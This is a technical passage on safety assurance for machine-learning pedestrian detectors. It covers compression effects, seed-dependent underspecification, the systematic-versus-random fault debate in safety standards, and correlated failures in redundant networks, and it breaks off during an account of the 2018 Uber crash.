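|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of parameters pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integers | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

The test used a significance level of 5%, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear to shift by chance. The results for 16-bit numbers and 30% pruning are therefore barely distinguishable from no effect. Removing half of the parameters lowered accuracy by less than one point but shifted 170 classes. Some classes gained relative to the average and others lost, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain. Quantisation to 8 bits did much less damage of this kind than heavy pruning.

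To find out how the affected images differed from the others, the researchers had 85 people describe 1,230 photographs without knowing which were affected. Of the affected images, 59% contained several objects that could justify different labels, compared with 40% of the others. In 20% of the affected images, the label was wrong or the picture did not contain enough information to determine it, compared with 9% of the others. Some of what compression "forgets" is thus labels that were arbitrary. Such labels do not explain the loss of robustness. On images with shot noise, the grain that cameras produce in low light, networks pruned by 90% were 40% less accurate than unpruned ones, but they were only 5% less accurate on ordinary images.

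Later work has mostly confirmed that pruning harms some classes more than others. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) lists several studies, including a proof that pruning distorts recall even when all classes are equally common. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that rare classes in medical images generally lost accuracy earlier and more severely than common ones. But *Input-Layer Starvation* also found that, in small networks that detect computer intrusions, most of the damage was avoidable because it came from pruning every layer separately, including the small first layer. The loss of capacity itself caused a smaller part of the damage.

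### Compressed object detectors

Recent tests on object detectors show similar results. *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025) removed 65% to 70% of the parameters of three detectors trained on KITTI, and their mAP rose by 0.5% to 0.7%. Because mAP is an average over classes, it doesn't show which objects gained and which lost. *MCAQ-YOLO* (2025) reports the loss by class for a detector with only 3 to 6 bits per number. Helmets lost 4% to 6% of their mAP and people lost 15% to 18%, which the study attributes to people's varied poses and clothing and to their being partly hidden.

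Compression can also change the balance between misses and false alarms. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) quantised a ship detector for satellites to 8 bits. Precision rose slightly, from 85.4% to 86.4%, but missed ships increased from 267 to 394 out of 1,649. Most of these ships were still in the network's output. The compressed network gave lower confidence to three quarters of the ships that both versions found, so more fell below the threshold of 0.30. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 cut the share of missed ships from 24% to 17%, close to the original 16%, but produced more false alarms. A threshold like SMIRK's 0.448 is therefore valid only for the version of the network on which developers chose it.

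It is hard to predict how much a given detector will lose. Karjol and Hanna found that 8-bit quantisation harmed their large detector most and attributed this to its wider spread of parameter values. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, used the same conversion software on a newer YOLO generation and everyday photographs, and found the opposite. All scores are mAP at an IoU limit of 0.5:

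| Study | Detector | 32 bits | 8 bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karjol and Hanna | YOLOv8, small | 0.533 | 0.502 | −6% |
| Karjol and Hanna | YOLOv8, large | 0.595 | 0.456 | −23% |
| Karimov and colleagues | YOLO12, nano | 0.569 | 0.479 | −16% |
| Karimov and colleagues | YOLO12, small | 0.646 | 0.567 | −12% |
| Karimov and colleagues | YOLO12, extra large | 0.719 | 0.688 | −4% |

The fall in mAP again understates the fall in recall. For the small YOLOv8 detector, mAP fell by 6% but recall fell by 12%, from 0.480 to 0.421. Distillation did not prevent this, as a distilled detector of the same size had a recall of 0.423 after quantisation, though its precision was much better (0.748 compared with 0.653). Karjol and Hanna also credit distillation with making the network robust to quantisation, but their ordinary small detector lost about as little mAP as the distilled one (5.8% and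 5.6%), so the network's small size is the more likely reason.

Quantisation may also make detectors less robust to degraded images. Light noise reduced the mAP of the large YOLO12 by 12.0% at 32 bits and by 18.4% at 8 bits. With blur, the two versions differed little at most model sizes, and the 8-bit version sometimes lost slightly less accuracy. Karimov and colleagues added degraded images to the calibration set, but this clearly helped only the largest network. *Recti-Q* (2026) found a similar loss of robustness in 4-bit image classifiers and recovered a substantial part of it with a small add-on to the network.

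Small numerical changes to a network can have large effects on driving. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) compressed the network that steers a simulated toy car from 73,986 parameters to 6,210, leaving the perception component unchanged. After distillation, the compressed network passed all five driving tasks. They then made two 8-bit versions of it. One stopped correctly at a stop line but never set off again in five of eight runs. The other, which they had trained further to adapt it to the lower precision, drove across the line in four of eight runs. The version that ran the stop line matched the original network's commands more closely than the one that stayed stopped, so a comparison of outputs would have favoured the more dangerous version. An 8-bit version of the unpruned network passed every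 task. The study covers only one small network and eight runs per task, but it illustrates why engineers need to test the compressed network in the complete system.

### Networks that differ only in a random seed

Developers can get different behaviour even without compressing anything. A deliberately tiny model shows how. Suppose a detector computes a score

*w*₁ × (head visible) + *w*₂ × (legs visible)

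where each term in brackets is 1 or 0, and the score should be 2 for a pedestrian. In all the training images, people are visible from head to foot, so any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the result depends on where it starts:

| Starting weights | Final weights | Whole person | Head only, behind a parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
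| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4, 0 | 3, −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 4 | −1, 3 | 2 | −1 |

A test set of fully visible people cannot distinguish these detectors, but the third would reject someone standing behind a parked car.

This is underspecification, in which many different networks score equally well on the training and test criteria but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for it in full-sized networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with identical code and data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting parameters. They also took BiT, a larger network that others had already trained on 300 million images, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 separate times.

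All the networks then took stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test set does not cover. Some used strongly altered versions of the test images. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation between networks:

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
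| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 networks' accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Two networks one standard deviation above and below the average would score 22% and 17% on the pixelated images. The variation on ObjectNet was much smaller, though still larger than chance would explain. All the BiT networks started from the same pre-trained parameters, so their results probably understate how much networks trained entirely separately would differ.

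Two ResNet-50 networks with equal accuracy on ordinary test images still disagreed on 16% of them, and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet. Each misclassified about 24% of the ordinary images, so up to a third of the images one network got wrong could be ones the other got right.

The medical experiments are closer to actual use but smaller. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease differed only in how the researchers initialised the last stage of training. They performed similarly on pictures from the four types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on a fifth type. There were only 287 pictures from the fifth type, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample did not account for the greater variation. Two of the networks gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable on all four familiar camera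 types but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth.

In a similar experiment with ten networks that identify skin conditions, accuracy varied more between networks on some skin types than on all images together. The small number of images could explain this for every type except type IV on a six-step scale from light to dark, where the *p*-value was 0.03. Since the researchers tested four types, one such value is weak evidence, and they call the result exploratory.

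### Attempts to remove the ambiguity

Training several networks and keeping the one that does best on stress tests works only for the conditions tested. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a network's accuracy on one kind of altered image and its accuracy on another, so the best network for pixelated images may be mediocre on low-contrast ones.

Developers can also add data that rule out some of the candidate networks. In the tiny model, adding one training image of a head without legs, with a target score of 2, leaves only the weights 2 and 0. But that detector misses people whose heads are hidden. If developers also add an image of legs without a head, no pair of weights gives 2 in all three cases, so the model needs more capacity. Adding data to resolve an underspecified task can therefore leave the network too small to learn it.

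Another approach is to run several networks and average their outputs. Their disagreement helps reveal unfamiliar inputs, but each additional network needs more computing time. Larger networks with more training data reduce the problem without removing it. Two BiT networks disagreed on only 6% of ordinary images, but on images with altered contrast they varied more than the ResNet-50 networks did. D'Amour and colleagues recommend building the required behaviour into training for each application, which means someone must first state at least part of that behaviour. Their results suggest that this training need not lower ordinary accuracy.

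### Shortcuts in the data

A different problem arises when the data do favour one solution, but it is the wrong one. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the one its makers intended it to use. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink contained information from their examination that the skin in the picture might not. Any network that made the best possible predictions on such data would have to use the ink. In practice, the network is supposed to help before a doctor has reached a judgement, so the marks would be missing.

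Training again with another seed would not fix this, because using the ink improves accuracy on these data whatever the seed. Developers have to change the data, for example by removing the marks or photographing lesions before anyone draws on them. With underspecification, the same data and code may already be able to produce a network with the intended behaviour, but the ordinary test cannot identify it. Retraining with several seeds helps to tell the two problems apart, since a shortcut that improves accuracy on the data should appear in every network. The two can overlap, however, because networks that differ only in their seed can learn different shortcuts when the data contain several.

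### Retraining to the same requirements

Developers routinely retrain networks to add new data, correct a known weakness or move to a new computer. If SMIRK's developers retrained their detector with a new seed, it might again miss about 200 of the 152,000 verification pedestrians and easily meet the 7% limit, but some of the people it missed would probably be different. Even if the newly missed people were mostly children, the mAP and the overall miss rate could stay the same. It is disputed whether such variation makes a network's errors "random" in the sense of the safety standards.

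For conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and retest only those. Retraining a network can change every parameter at once, and there is no comparable way to confine its effects. An analysis of where the old network failed can therefore only suggest where the new one might fail. Engineers have to repeat the tests for each known group of cases after every retraining or compression, even if the requirements, training code and overall score are unchanged.

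## Systematic fault, random fault or a third kind

Functional safety standards reserve the term "random failure" for hardware that breaks down during use, and they require different work for random failures than for systematic ones. A trained network's errors can also look random, because two training runs can produce networks that miss different pedestrians. Engineers disagree about which rules apply to these errors. The answer affects how they assess the network and whether they can treat a second network as a backup.

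### What the standards mean by random

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 and several other industry standards derive. It defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from the hardware degrading. ISO 26262, as quoted in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), defines it as one that occurs unpredictably during the life of a hardware element and follows a probability distribution.

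IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI and functional safety, uses the same definition. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces that report unchanged.

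Engineers can predict how often hardware of a given type will fail, so they add up the failure rates of the parts and compare the total with a limit. They cannot predict systematic failures this way, so they follow a stricter development process, with more reviews and tests, when a failure would be more dangerous. ISO 26262 applies both approaches to hardware but only the second to software.

### Why a frozen network looks systematic

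The argument for calling a network's errors systematic has three premises:

1. Developers freeze the parameters before release, so the same input always produces the same output.
2. A wrong output therefore has a definite cause in the data, the loss function, the architecture or the training.
3. Repairing the car's computer does not remove the error. Only a different network, or a change elsewhere in the system, does.

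Software engineers have long regarded faults in programs as systematic. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly use the same variable at the same moment. The failure may appear at unpredictable times, but its cause is in the code of every copy. Khlaaf concludes that methods based on component failure rates do not suit machine learning, because they do not reveal the design problems behind its failures. Khlaaf also calls the behaviour of learned models non-deterministic, which seems to contradict the premise that systematic faults produce repeatable failures. The conclusion still holds because it depends on where failures come from, not on whether they repeat.

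Safety specialists debated the premises in a December 2019 mailing-list thread, *Failure Modes in ML*. Jones (2019) wrote that learned models "are essentially programs", and that programs do not always behave as expected. Hunter (2019) thought it too early to dismiss their failures as merely systematic. He accepted that the failures have a definite cause in the learning process, the environment and the data, but asked whether a change of design could eliminate them. Ladkin (2019) doubted that they even have a definite cause, because training and running a network involve trillions of calculations and he did not think anyone could determine the effect of the rounding errors.

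Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order each time, so the same image can produce slightly different confidence scores. If a pedestrian's score were within a millionth of SMIRK's threshold of 0.448, the system might brake on one run and not on the next.

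Developers can usually force a fixed order of calculation, though this slows the calculation down. Rounding during training can have a larger effect because it can lead to different parameters, but that effect stops changing once the parameters are frozen. In both cases the error still has a cause, which may be impossible to trace, but the definition does not require tracing it.

The first premise fails for networks that keep learning in use. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes a NASA project in which a network translated a pilot's ordinary steering commands into engine thrust, so that a large airliner could fly without its control surfaces. The network kept adapting during flight, so the same command could have different effects at different times. Hunter pointed out that such a system can acquire new systematic faults after release.

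Hunter's question about the third premise is harder to answer. Retraining may correct one miss and cause others, and TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can weaken the measures against another. But the definition requires only that nothing short of a change can remove the failure. A failure can meet that definition even if the change that removes it has side effects, and corrections to ordinary software often introduce new faults too.

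Some errors remain whatever network the developers choose. Statisticians call the lowest average loss that any function could achieve the Bayes risk. Suppose a camera records ten identical images of a blurred shape four pixels wide, and the shape is a post in seven of them and a person in three. Any frozen network must give the same answer to all ten, so it gets at least three wrong. A sharper camera could separate the two cases. Fitting one is also a change of design, so the error is still systematic for the car as a whole, although no change to the network would remove it.

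### Why a trained network looks random

Braband and Schäbe reach the opposite conclusion by starting from how training works:

1. Training fits a function to data, much as a statistician fits a line to points, so a trained network is a statistical model.
2. The data are a sample. Another sample would have given other parameters, so the parameters are random values with some spread.
3. The network's decisions therefore contain random errors, and engineers can predict its behaviour only statistically.
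4. Standards limit the rate of dangerous random failures, so the network has to use up part of that allowance.

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SIL) that limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. For a function that acts only when needed, SIL 1 allows a dangerous failure in at most one in ten demands, and SIL 4 in at most one in 10,000.

Braband and Schäbe illustrate their method with a device that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. The measurements of each group follow a normal distribution, and the device answers "left" up to a threshold *z* and "right" above it. If calling a left object "right" is dangerous, the probability of a dangerous error is

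*α* = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*)/*σ*)

where *m* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the left objects and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Engineers do not know *m* and *σ*, so they estimate them from examples and then use pessimistic limits for both. Each limit has a probability *γ* of not being pessimistic enough, and the device's share of the allowance is *α* + 2*γ*. For SIL 1, Braband and Schäbe give half of the 0.1 to the hardware and half to the algorithm. They then divide the algorithm's 0.05 into *α* = 0.025 and *γ* = 0.0125.

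Suppose the left objects in the sample have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If these were the true values, *z* would have to be 1.96. With pessimistic limits based on 100 examples, it rises to about 2.6, and with ten examples to about 4.8. So when the engineers have fewer examples, the right objects must lie further away for the device to be of any use.

Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the form of the distribution is known. They end by challenging the field to make a safety argument for classifying points on a plane when nobody knows how the points arise. Making such an argument for camera images is much harder. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* explains that a probability is measurable only if people know the range of possible outcomes and the structure that produces them. People don't completely know either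 one for an open road.

Another difficulty is that *α* and *γ* are probabilities of different things. *α* is the chance that the device misclassifies the next left object. *γ* is the chance that the engineers drew a misleading sample, and if they did, every device they sell may have too low a threshold for as long as it is in use. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that *γ* needs a Bayesian interpretation, as a degree of belief about a fixed but unknown value. Adding the two numbers gives a cautious total, but a bad sample, like a systematic fault, affects the whole fleet at once.

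The same objection applies to Delseny and colleagues, who argue that learned components have both systematic and random errors. One of their reasons is that the result of training varies with the data sample. This variation is between networks that developers might have trained, and it ends when they release one. Delseny and colleagues also propose that the specification of a learned component include an acceptable error rate, as it would for a piece of hardware, and this proposal doesn't depend on their reasoning about training.

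Braband and Schäbe also mention *λ*<sub>AI</sub>, a measure similar to a hazard rate that Putzer proposed in 2019, but note that he does not define it precisely. Any hourly failure rate depends heavily on where the car drives. In an example by Delseny and colleagues, a network fails to recognise one obstacle in 1,000. That gives 0.06 failures an hour in a city with one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 in the country with one obstacle an hour. Hardware failure rates also vary with conditions such as heat and vibration, but engineers correct for these conditions, which a few numbers can describe. Correcting a network's failure rate would require a description of everything the car might see.

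### Random causes and random encounters

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate two claims. One is that the cause of an error is random, and the other is that the encounter with it is random. Let *F* be the set of all images on which a frozen network fails, and let *X* be the next image from the camera. The failure probability is

P(*X* is in *F*)

Training has fixed *F*, so it is no longer random. The traffic, the weather and the people on the road determine *X*, which engineers can reasonably treat as random. A deterministic network therefore has a failure probability even though its fault is systematic.

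SMIRK's detector missed 210 of 152,186 pedestrians in its verification images, or 0.14%. Running the same test again would produce the same 210 misses. The 0.14% is the chance that a pedestrian picked at random from the set is one the detector missed, and it applies to the road only if the camera records similar images there in similar proportions.

The distinction between systematic and random faults matters most when many copies of a system are in use. A ticket machine whose software crashes on 29 February fails on one day in 1,461, and a machine with a part that wears out might fail just as often. Among 1,461 machines, wear would stop about one a day, while the software fault would stop none for 1,460 days and then all of them on the same day.

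Braband and Schäbe are therefore right that a network has a failure probability and that engineers must include it in the total risk. But this doesn't make the network's failures independent of each other, which calculations with random hardware failures often assume. TR 5469 comes close to this position. It notes that people often call the outputs of AI systems probabilistic although the algorithm is deterministic, and it recommends statistical evaluation if the test data are similar enough to the data in use. It cites Braband and Schäbe and adopts their steps of analysing the model and treating it as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour, but it omits their third step, counting the network's failures against the allowance for random failures. Ladkin calls such statistical methods controversial for safety-related software.

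### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448 avoids the choice between systematic and random faults by distinguishing hazards that involve a malfunction from those that don't. Nothing malfunctioned when SMIRK's detector missed the 210 pedestrians, so the underlying limitation would count as a functional insufficiency under the standard.

A functional insufficiency exactly fits the definition of a systematic failure, because it has a definite cause that only a change of design or documentation removes. A separate category is still useful because the categories in the standards determine what work engineers must do. The methods in ISO 26262 against systematic faults mostly check each stage of development against the stage before, so a network that correctly implements an incomplete specification would pass. Such a network also needs the treatment in ISO 21448, which requires engineers to search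 for situations that trigger harmful behaviour and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The car industry has since adopted this division for AI in general. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the draft of ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. Engineers therefore have to consider systematic faults, random hardware faults and output insufficiencies. The draft proposes a causal model that traces insufficiencies to classes of root causes, from which engineers derive safety requirements and countermeasures. It classifies errors by their effect on safety separately from their causes, because a trivial cause can have a grave effect and vice versa.

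ISO/PAS 8800 also extends the idea beyond perception. ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on awareness of the car's surroundings, so it does not cover an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, while ISO/PAS 8800 does.

### Guidance outside the car industry

TR 5469 applies to all industries and sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. They cannot fully do so for Class II, but additional methods can make up for the shortfall. For Class III, nobody knows of suitable methods. One product can contain several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained deep network is more likely to be Class II or III.

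The report also grades how the technology is used, from level A1, where it can make automated decisions within a safety system, to level D, where engineers have isolated it so it cannot affect the safety function. SMIRK's detector would be at A1. Existing standards are enough for every class at level D. The report lists no adequate set of methods for Class III technology at any other level.

A pedestrian detector can therefore be used only if it belongs in Class II rather than Class III, which depends on whether its developers can find methods that reduce the risk enough. The report suggests looking for causes of failure in the datasets, the model, the learning process and the connection between the machine learning work and the safety work.

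Ladkin points out that TR 5469 contains only guidance, not requirements, although courts may still take it as evidence of good professional practice. He also argues that its general picture of AI, in which an algorithm queries a model that holds knowledge, does not fit adaptive controllers like NASA's. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, which is a technical specification and so can set requirements. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but Braband and Schäbe read this as a rule about systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault, not about AI that performs the main function. TR 5469 notes that this part of IEC 61508 is under review.

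### Six test cases

The categories are easier to judge when applied to particular errors:

| Case | Is the error in every copy? | What removes it? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network misses a person each time it receives a certain image | yes | a different network, or a change elsewhere in the system | systematic |
| Radiation flips a bit in one car's memory | no | reloading the parameters | random hardware fault |
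| An unlucky random seed produces a poor network | yes | retraining | systematic after release |
| Annotators mislabelled the data | yes | correcting the labels and retraining | systematic |
| The developers chose an unsuitable loss function | yes | changing the loss and retraining | systematic |
| The network is too small for its task | yes | a larger network, perhaps with a faster computer | systematic |

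A car on the road almost never receives the same image twice. Even if the car and the pedestrian both stand still, camera noise changes the pixel values between images. Such small changes can alter a network's output, as Azulay and Weiss found with one-pixel shifts. The noise is random, but every copy of the network is equally sensitive to it.

The flipped bit is the only clear random fault in the table. Its effect depends on which bit flips. If a parameter of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. TR 5469 reports that deep networks are not very vulnerable to such errors overall. It suggests deliberately changing individual parameters to find where a flipped bit would matter.

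A fault caused by the random seed is the hardest case to classify, because the seed is drawn at random. But the developers draw it once, before release, and copy the resulting network into every car. An unlucky seed therefore resembles a badly adjusted factory machine that makes a series of identical defective parts, and IEC 61508 includes the manufacturing process among the things engineers may have to change to remove a systematic failure. If a manufacturer trained a separate network for each car, the errors would vary between cars as mechanical tolerances do, but an affected car would still have its error from the first day onward.

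For labels, it matters whether the annotators' mistakes follow a pattern. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probability equals the share of similar examples that carry the label. If annotators overlook 5% of pedestrians at random, the ideal network gives pedestrians a probability of 0.95 instead of 1, a systematic error that is harmless with a threshold of 0.448. If they overlook everyone in a wheelchair, and the network can tell wheelchair users from other pedestrians, the ideal network makes a dangerous systematic error by giving wheelchair users a probability near 0.

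Statistical theory divides a network's avoidable errors into three kinds, which partly match the table. As Delseny and colleagues describe them, approximation error arises when the architecture cannot represent quite the right function, for example because the network is too small. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample. Optimisation error arises when training does not find the best parameters for those data, for example because of an unlucky seed. This division assumes that the loss function and the labels express the right goal, so it leaves out errors in either.

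### Specification or performance

ISO 21448 divides functional insufficiencies into specification insufficiencies, where the specification is wrong or incomplete, and performance insufficiencies, where a component's technical ability is limited. Engineers correct a specification insufficiency by changing the requirements, and a better network trained to the old requirements may not help. They correct a performance insufficiency by improving the component or restricting where the car may drive.

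If one company writes the requirements and another trains the network, the classification may also affect who has to pay. Kuwajima and colleagues treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as part of the design. Under their scheme, a wrong label in the test data is a defect in the specification, which both companies agreed on, while a wrong label in the training data is the developer's mistake.

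A badly chosen loss function can be seen either way. Suppose the developers used ordinary cross-entropy, and the network detects distant pedestrians well but misses too many close ones.

The argument for calling a wrong loss function a specification insufficiency is that the loss defines how bad each error is compared with the others, which is a requirement on the component. TR 5469 supports this view, observing that the choice of training data, together with the loss function, replaces a formal specification of behaviour. In many projects only the loss ranks the errors, so if its ranking is wrong, the only specification of that ranking is wrong.

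The argument for calling this a performance insufficiency is that the loss is a tool for producing a network, like a compiler setting, and the requirements exist independently of it. The loss is also an unreliable way to state a requirement. Byrd and Lipton found that loss weights can lose their effect during long training, so the finished network may not reflect the ranking the loss expresses. A specification should define the required behaviour even when the component fails to achieve it, and here that definition would have to be written somewhere other than the loss.

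In a given project, the written requirements can show whether the fault lies in the specification or the network. If they include a separate limit for close pedestrians and the network exceeds it, the network failed to meet an adequate specification. If they include only an overall limit and the network meets it, nobody can find the defect by comparing the network with its documents, and the requirements need correcting.

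A network that is too small looks like the standard example of limited technical ability. Its developers may have stated the task perfectly and chosen a good loss function, but no setting of the network's parameters performs the task. On this view, their reason for choosing a small network doesn't matter.

Yet the network's size often follows from other requirements, such as a limit on computing time or on the price of the on-board computer. If no network can meet both the accuracy and time requirements, the requirements contradict each other, which is a specification defect. A small network may also meet every written requirement while performing poorly on a rare group. If wheelchair users are again 2% of pedestrians, a network that misses half of them and 5% of everyone else has an overall miss rate of 5.9%, which is within SMIRK's limit of 7%. A larger network might find more wheelchair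 users, but the requirements would not oblige the developers to use one.

The two types can therefore occur together, and correcting one may reveal the other. If engineers add a limit for wheelchair users, the same small network that met the incomplete specification will violate the improved one.

### Two networks and one cause

Engineers often protect against random hardware failures by installing two channels, so that one can take over if the other fails. If each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. If half of each channel's misses have a cause that makes the other channel miss too, both miss about one pedestrian in 2,000. Failures that share a cause in this way are called common-cause failures.

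Write *p* for the miss rate of each channel and *β* for the share of its misses that have a common cause. The probability that both miss is then

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 1/1,000, this gives:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |

Even if only 1% of misses have a common cause, joint misses are eleven times as frequent as they would be if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel doesn't help against a cause that affects all three.

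Two identical copies of a network are the extreme case. They protect against a flipped bit, but given the same image they make the same mistake, so *β* is 100% for everything the network has learned wrongly. Two separately developed networks ought to do better. Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985) why even these do not normally fail independently. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a newly developed version fails on input *x*. The probability that two separately developed versions both fail on a random input is the average of *θ*², and

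average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if the networks failed independently. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, so otherwise joint failures are more frequent than independence would predict. Suppose that two scenes in 1,000 are so hard that any network has an even chance of missing the pedestrian, and that no network ever fails on the rest. Each network then misses one pedestrian in 1,000. Even if separate teams developed the two networks without any contact, both miss together in 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0005 of all scenes, which is again one in 2,000.

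Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence on conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and each version ran on a million test inputs. The versions were individually reliable, but they failed together far more often than independence could explain. More than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

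Neural networks that differ only in their random seed also share many errors. The figures of D'Amour and colleagues imply that two ResNet-50 networks, each wrong on about 24% of the ordinary test images, shared at least two thirds of their errors. Both were therefore wrong on at least 16% of the images, compared with about 6% (0.24 × 0.24) if their errors had been independent. For two of the larger BiT networks, the same calculation gives at least 11%, compared with 2% for independent errors, though these networks started from the same pre-trained parameters. Wrong or ambiguous labels make both networks look wrong on some images, so these figures may overstate the problem. The figures also come from classifying whole photographs rather than detecting pedestrians.

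Using different architectures does not necessarily prevent models from failing on the same inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) that convolutional networks with different architectures erred on the same images much more often than chance would explain. TR 5469 is too optimistic when it describes separately trained models as unlikely to fail on the same test cases. Its more detailed advice is better, as it recommends combining redundancy with different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors, and using verification, validation and simulation to support any claim that common causes are absent.

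Using different sensors is the most promising of these, because scenes that are difficult for one may be easy for the other. Darkness hampers a camera but not a radar, while a radar has trouble telling a person from a metal post. If the scenes that are hard for one sensor are mostly easy for the other, the two can fail together less often than independent channels would. The benefit also depends on how the software combines their outputs. SMIRK brakes only when both radar and camera report an object, which reduces false alarms but means that a miss by either sensor prevents braking. Letting either sensor trigger the brakes alone would reduce misses but increase false alarms.

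How much protection a system needs depends on how the network's error rate compares with the acceptable risk. Delseny and colleagues argue that if the network's rate is far higher, the system needs independent protection, and a more rigorous development process would make little difference. If the two are similar, engineers have to control both the network's errors and ordinary engineering faults. If the network's rate is far lower, ordinary faults dominate and the existing standards are enough.

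Braband and Schäbe would prefer a simple conventional system with the required safety integrity level (SIL) to check every dangerous decision of the AI and block it if necessary. The AI would then need no SIL of its own. This approach suits hazards that a simple program can recognise, such as a command to exceed a speed limit. It can also stop a car from braking for a pedestrian when the radar shows an empty road. It helps much less when the AI misses a pedestrian, because the checking system would have to recognise the person itself, which no simple program can do.

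## Road accidents and recalls as test cases

Real accidents are harder to classify than invented examples because outsiders rarely see a company's requirements, training data or loss function. But they can read investigators' reports and the forms that manufacturers file when they recall vehicles. (For an automated car, a recall usually means a software update.) These documents describe what a car did and often how its maker changed it afterwards.

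They also concern the whole driving system, of which perception is a part. Once the perception component has detected an object, other software predicts how it will move and plans the car's path and speed. A car that drives into a closed lane may have failed to detect the cones, or it may have detected them and given priority to something else. The remedy can help distinguish these cases, since a company that changes a rule about priorities presumably found a fault in it. But companies often change several things at once, or start with whatever is quickest to change.

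### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and obtained the car's recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), therefore gives an unusually detailed account of what the software computed before the crash.

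The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other". To predict an object's path, it combined the object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary, and it gave no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk.

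| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
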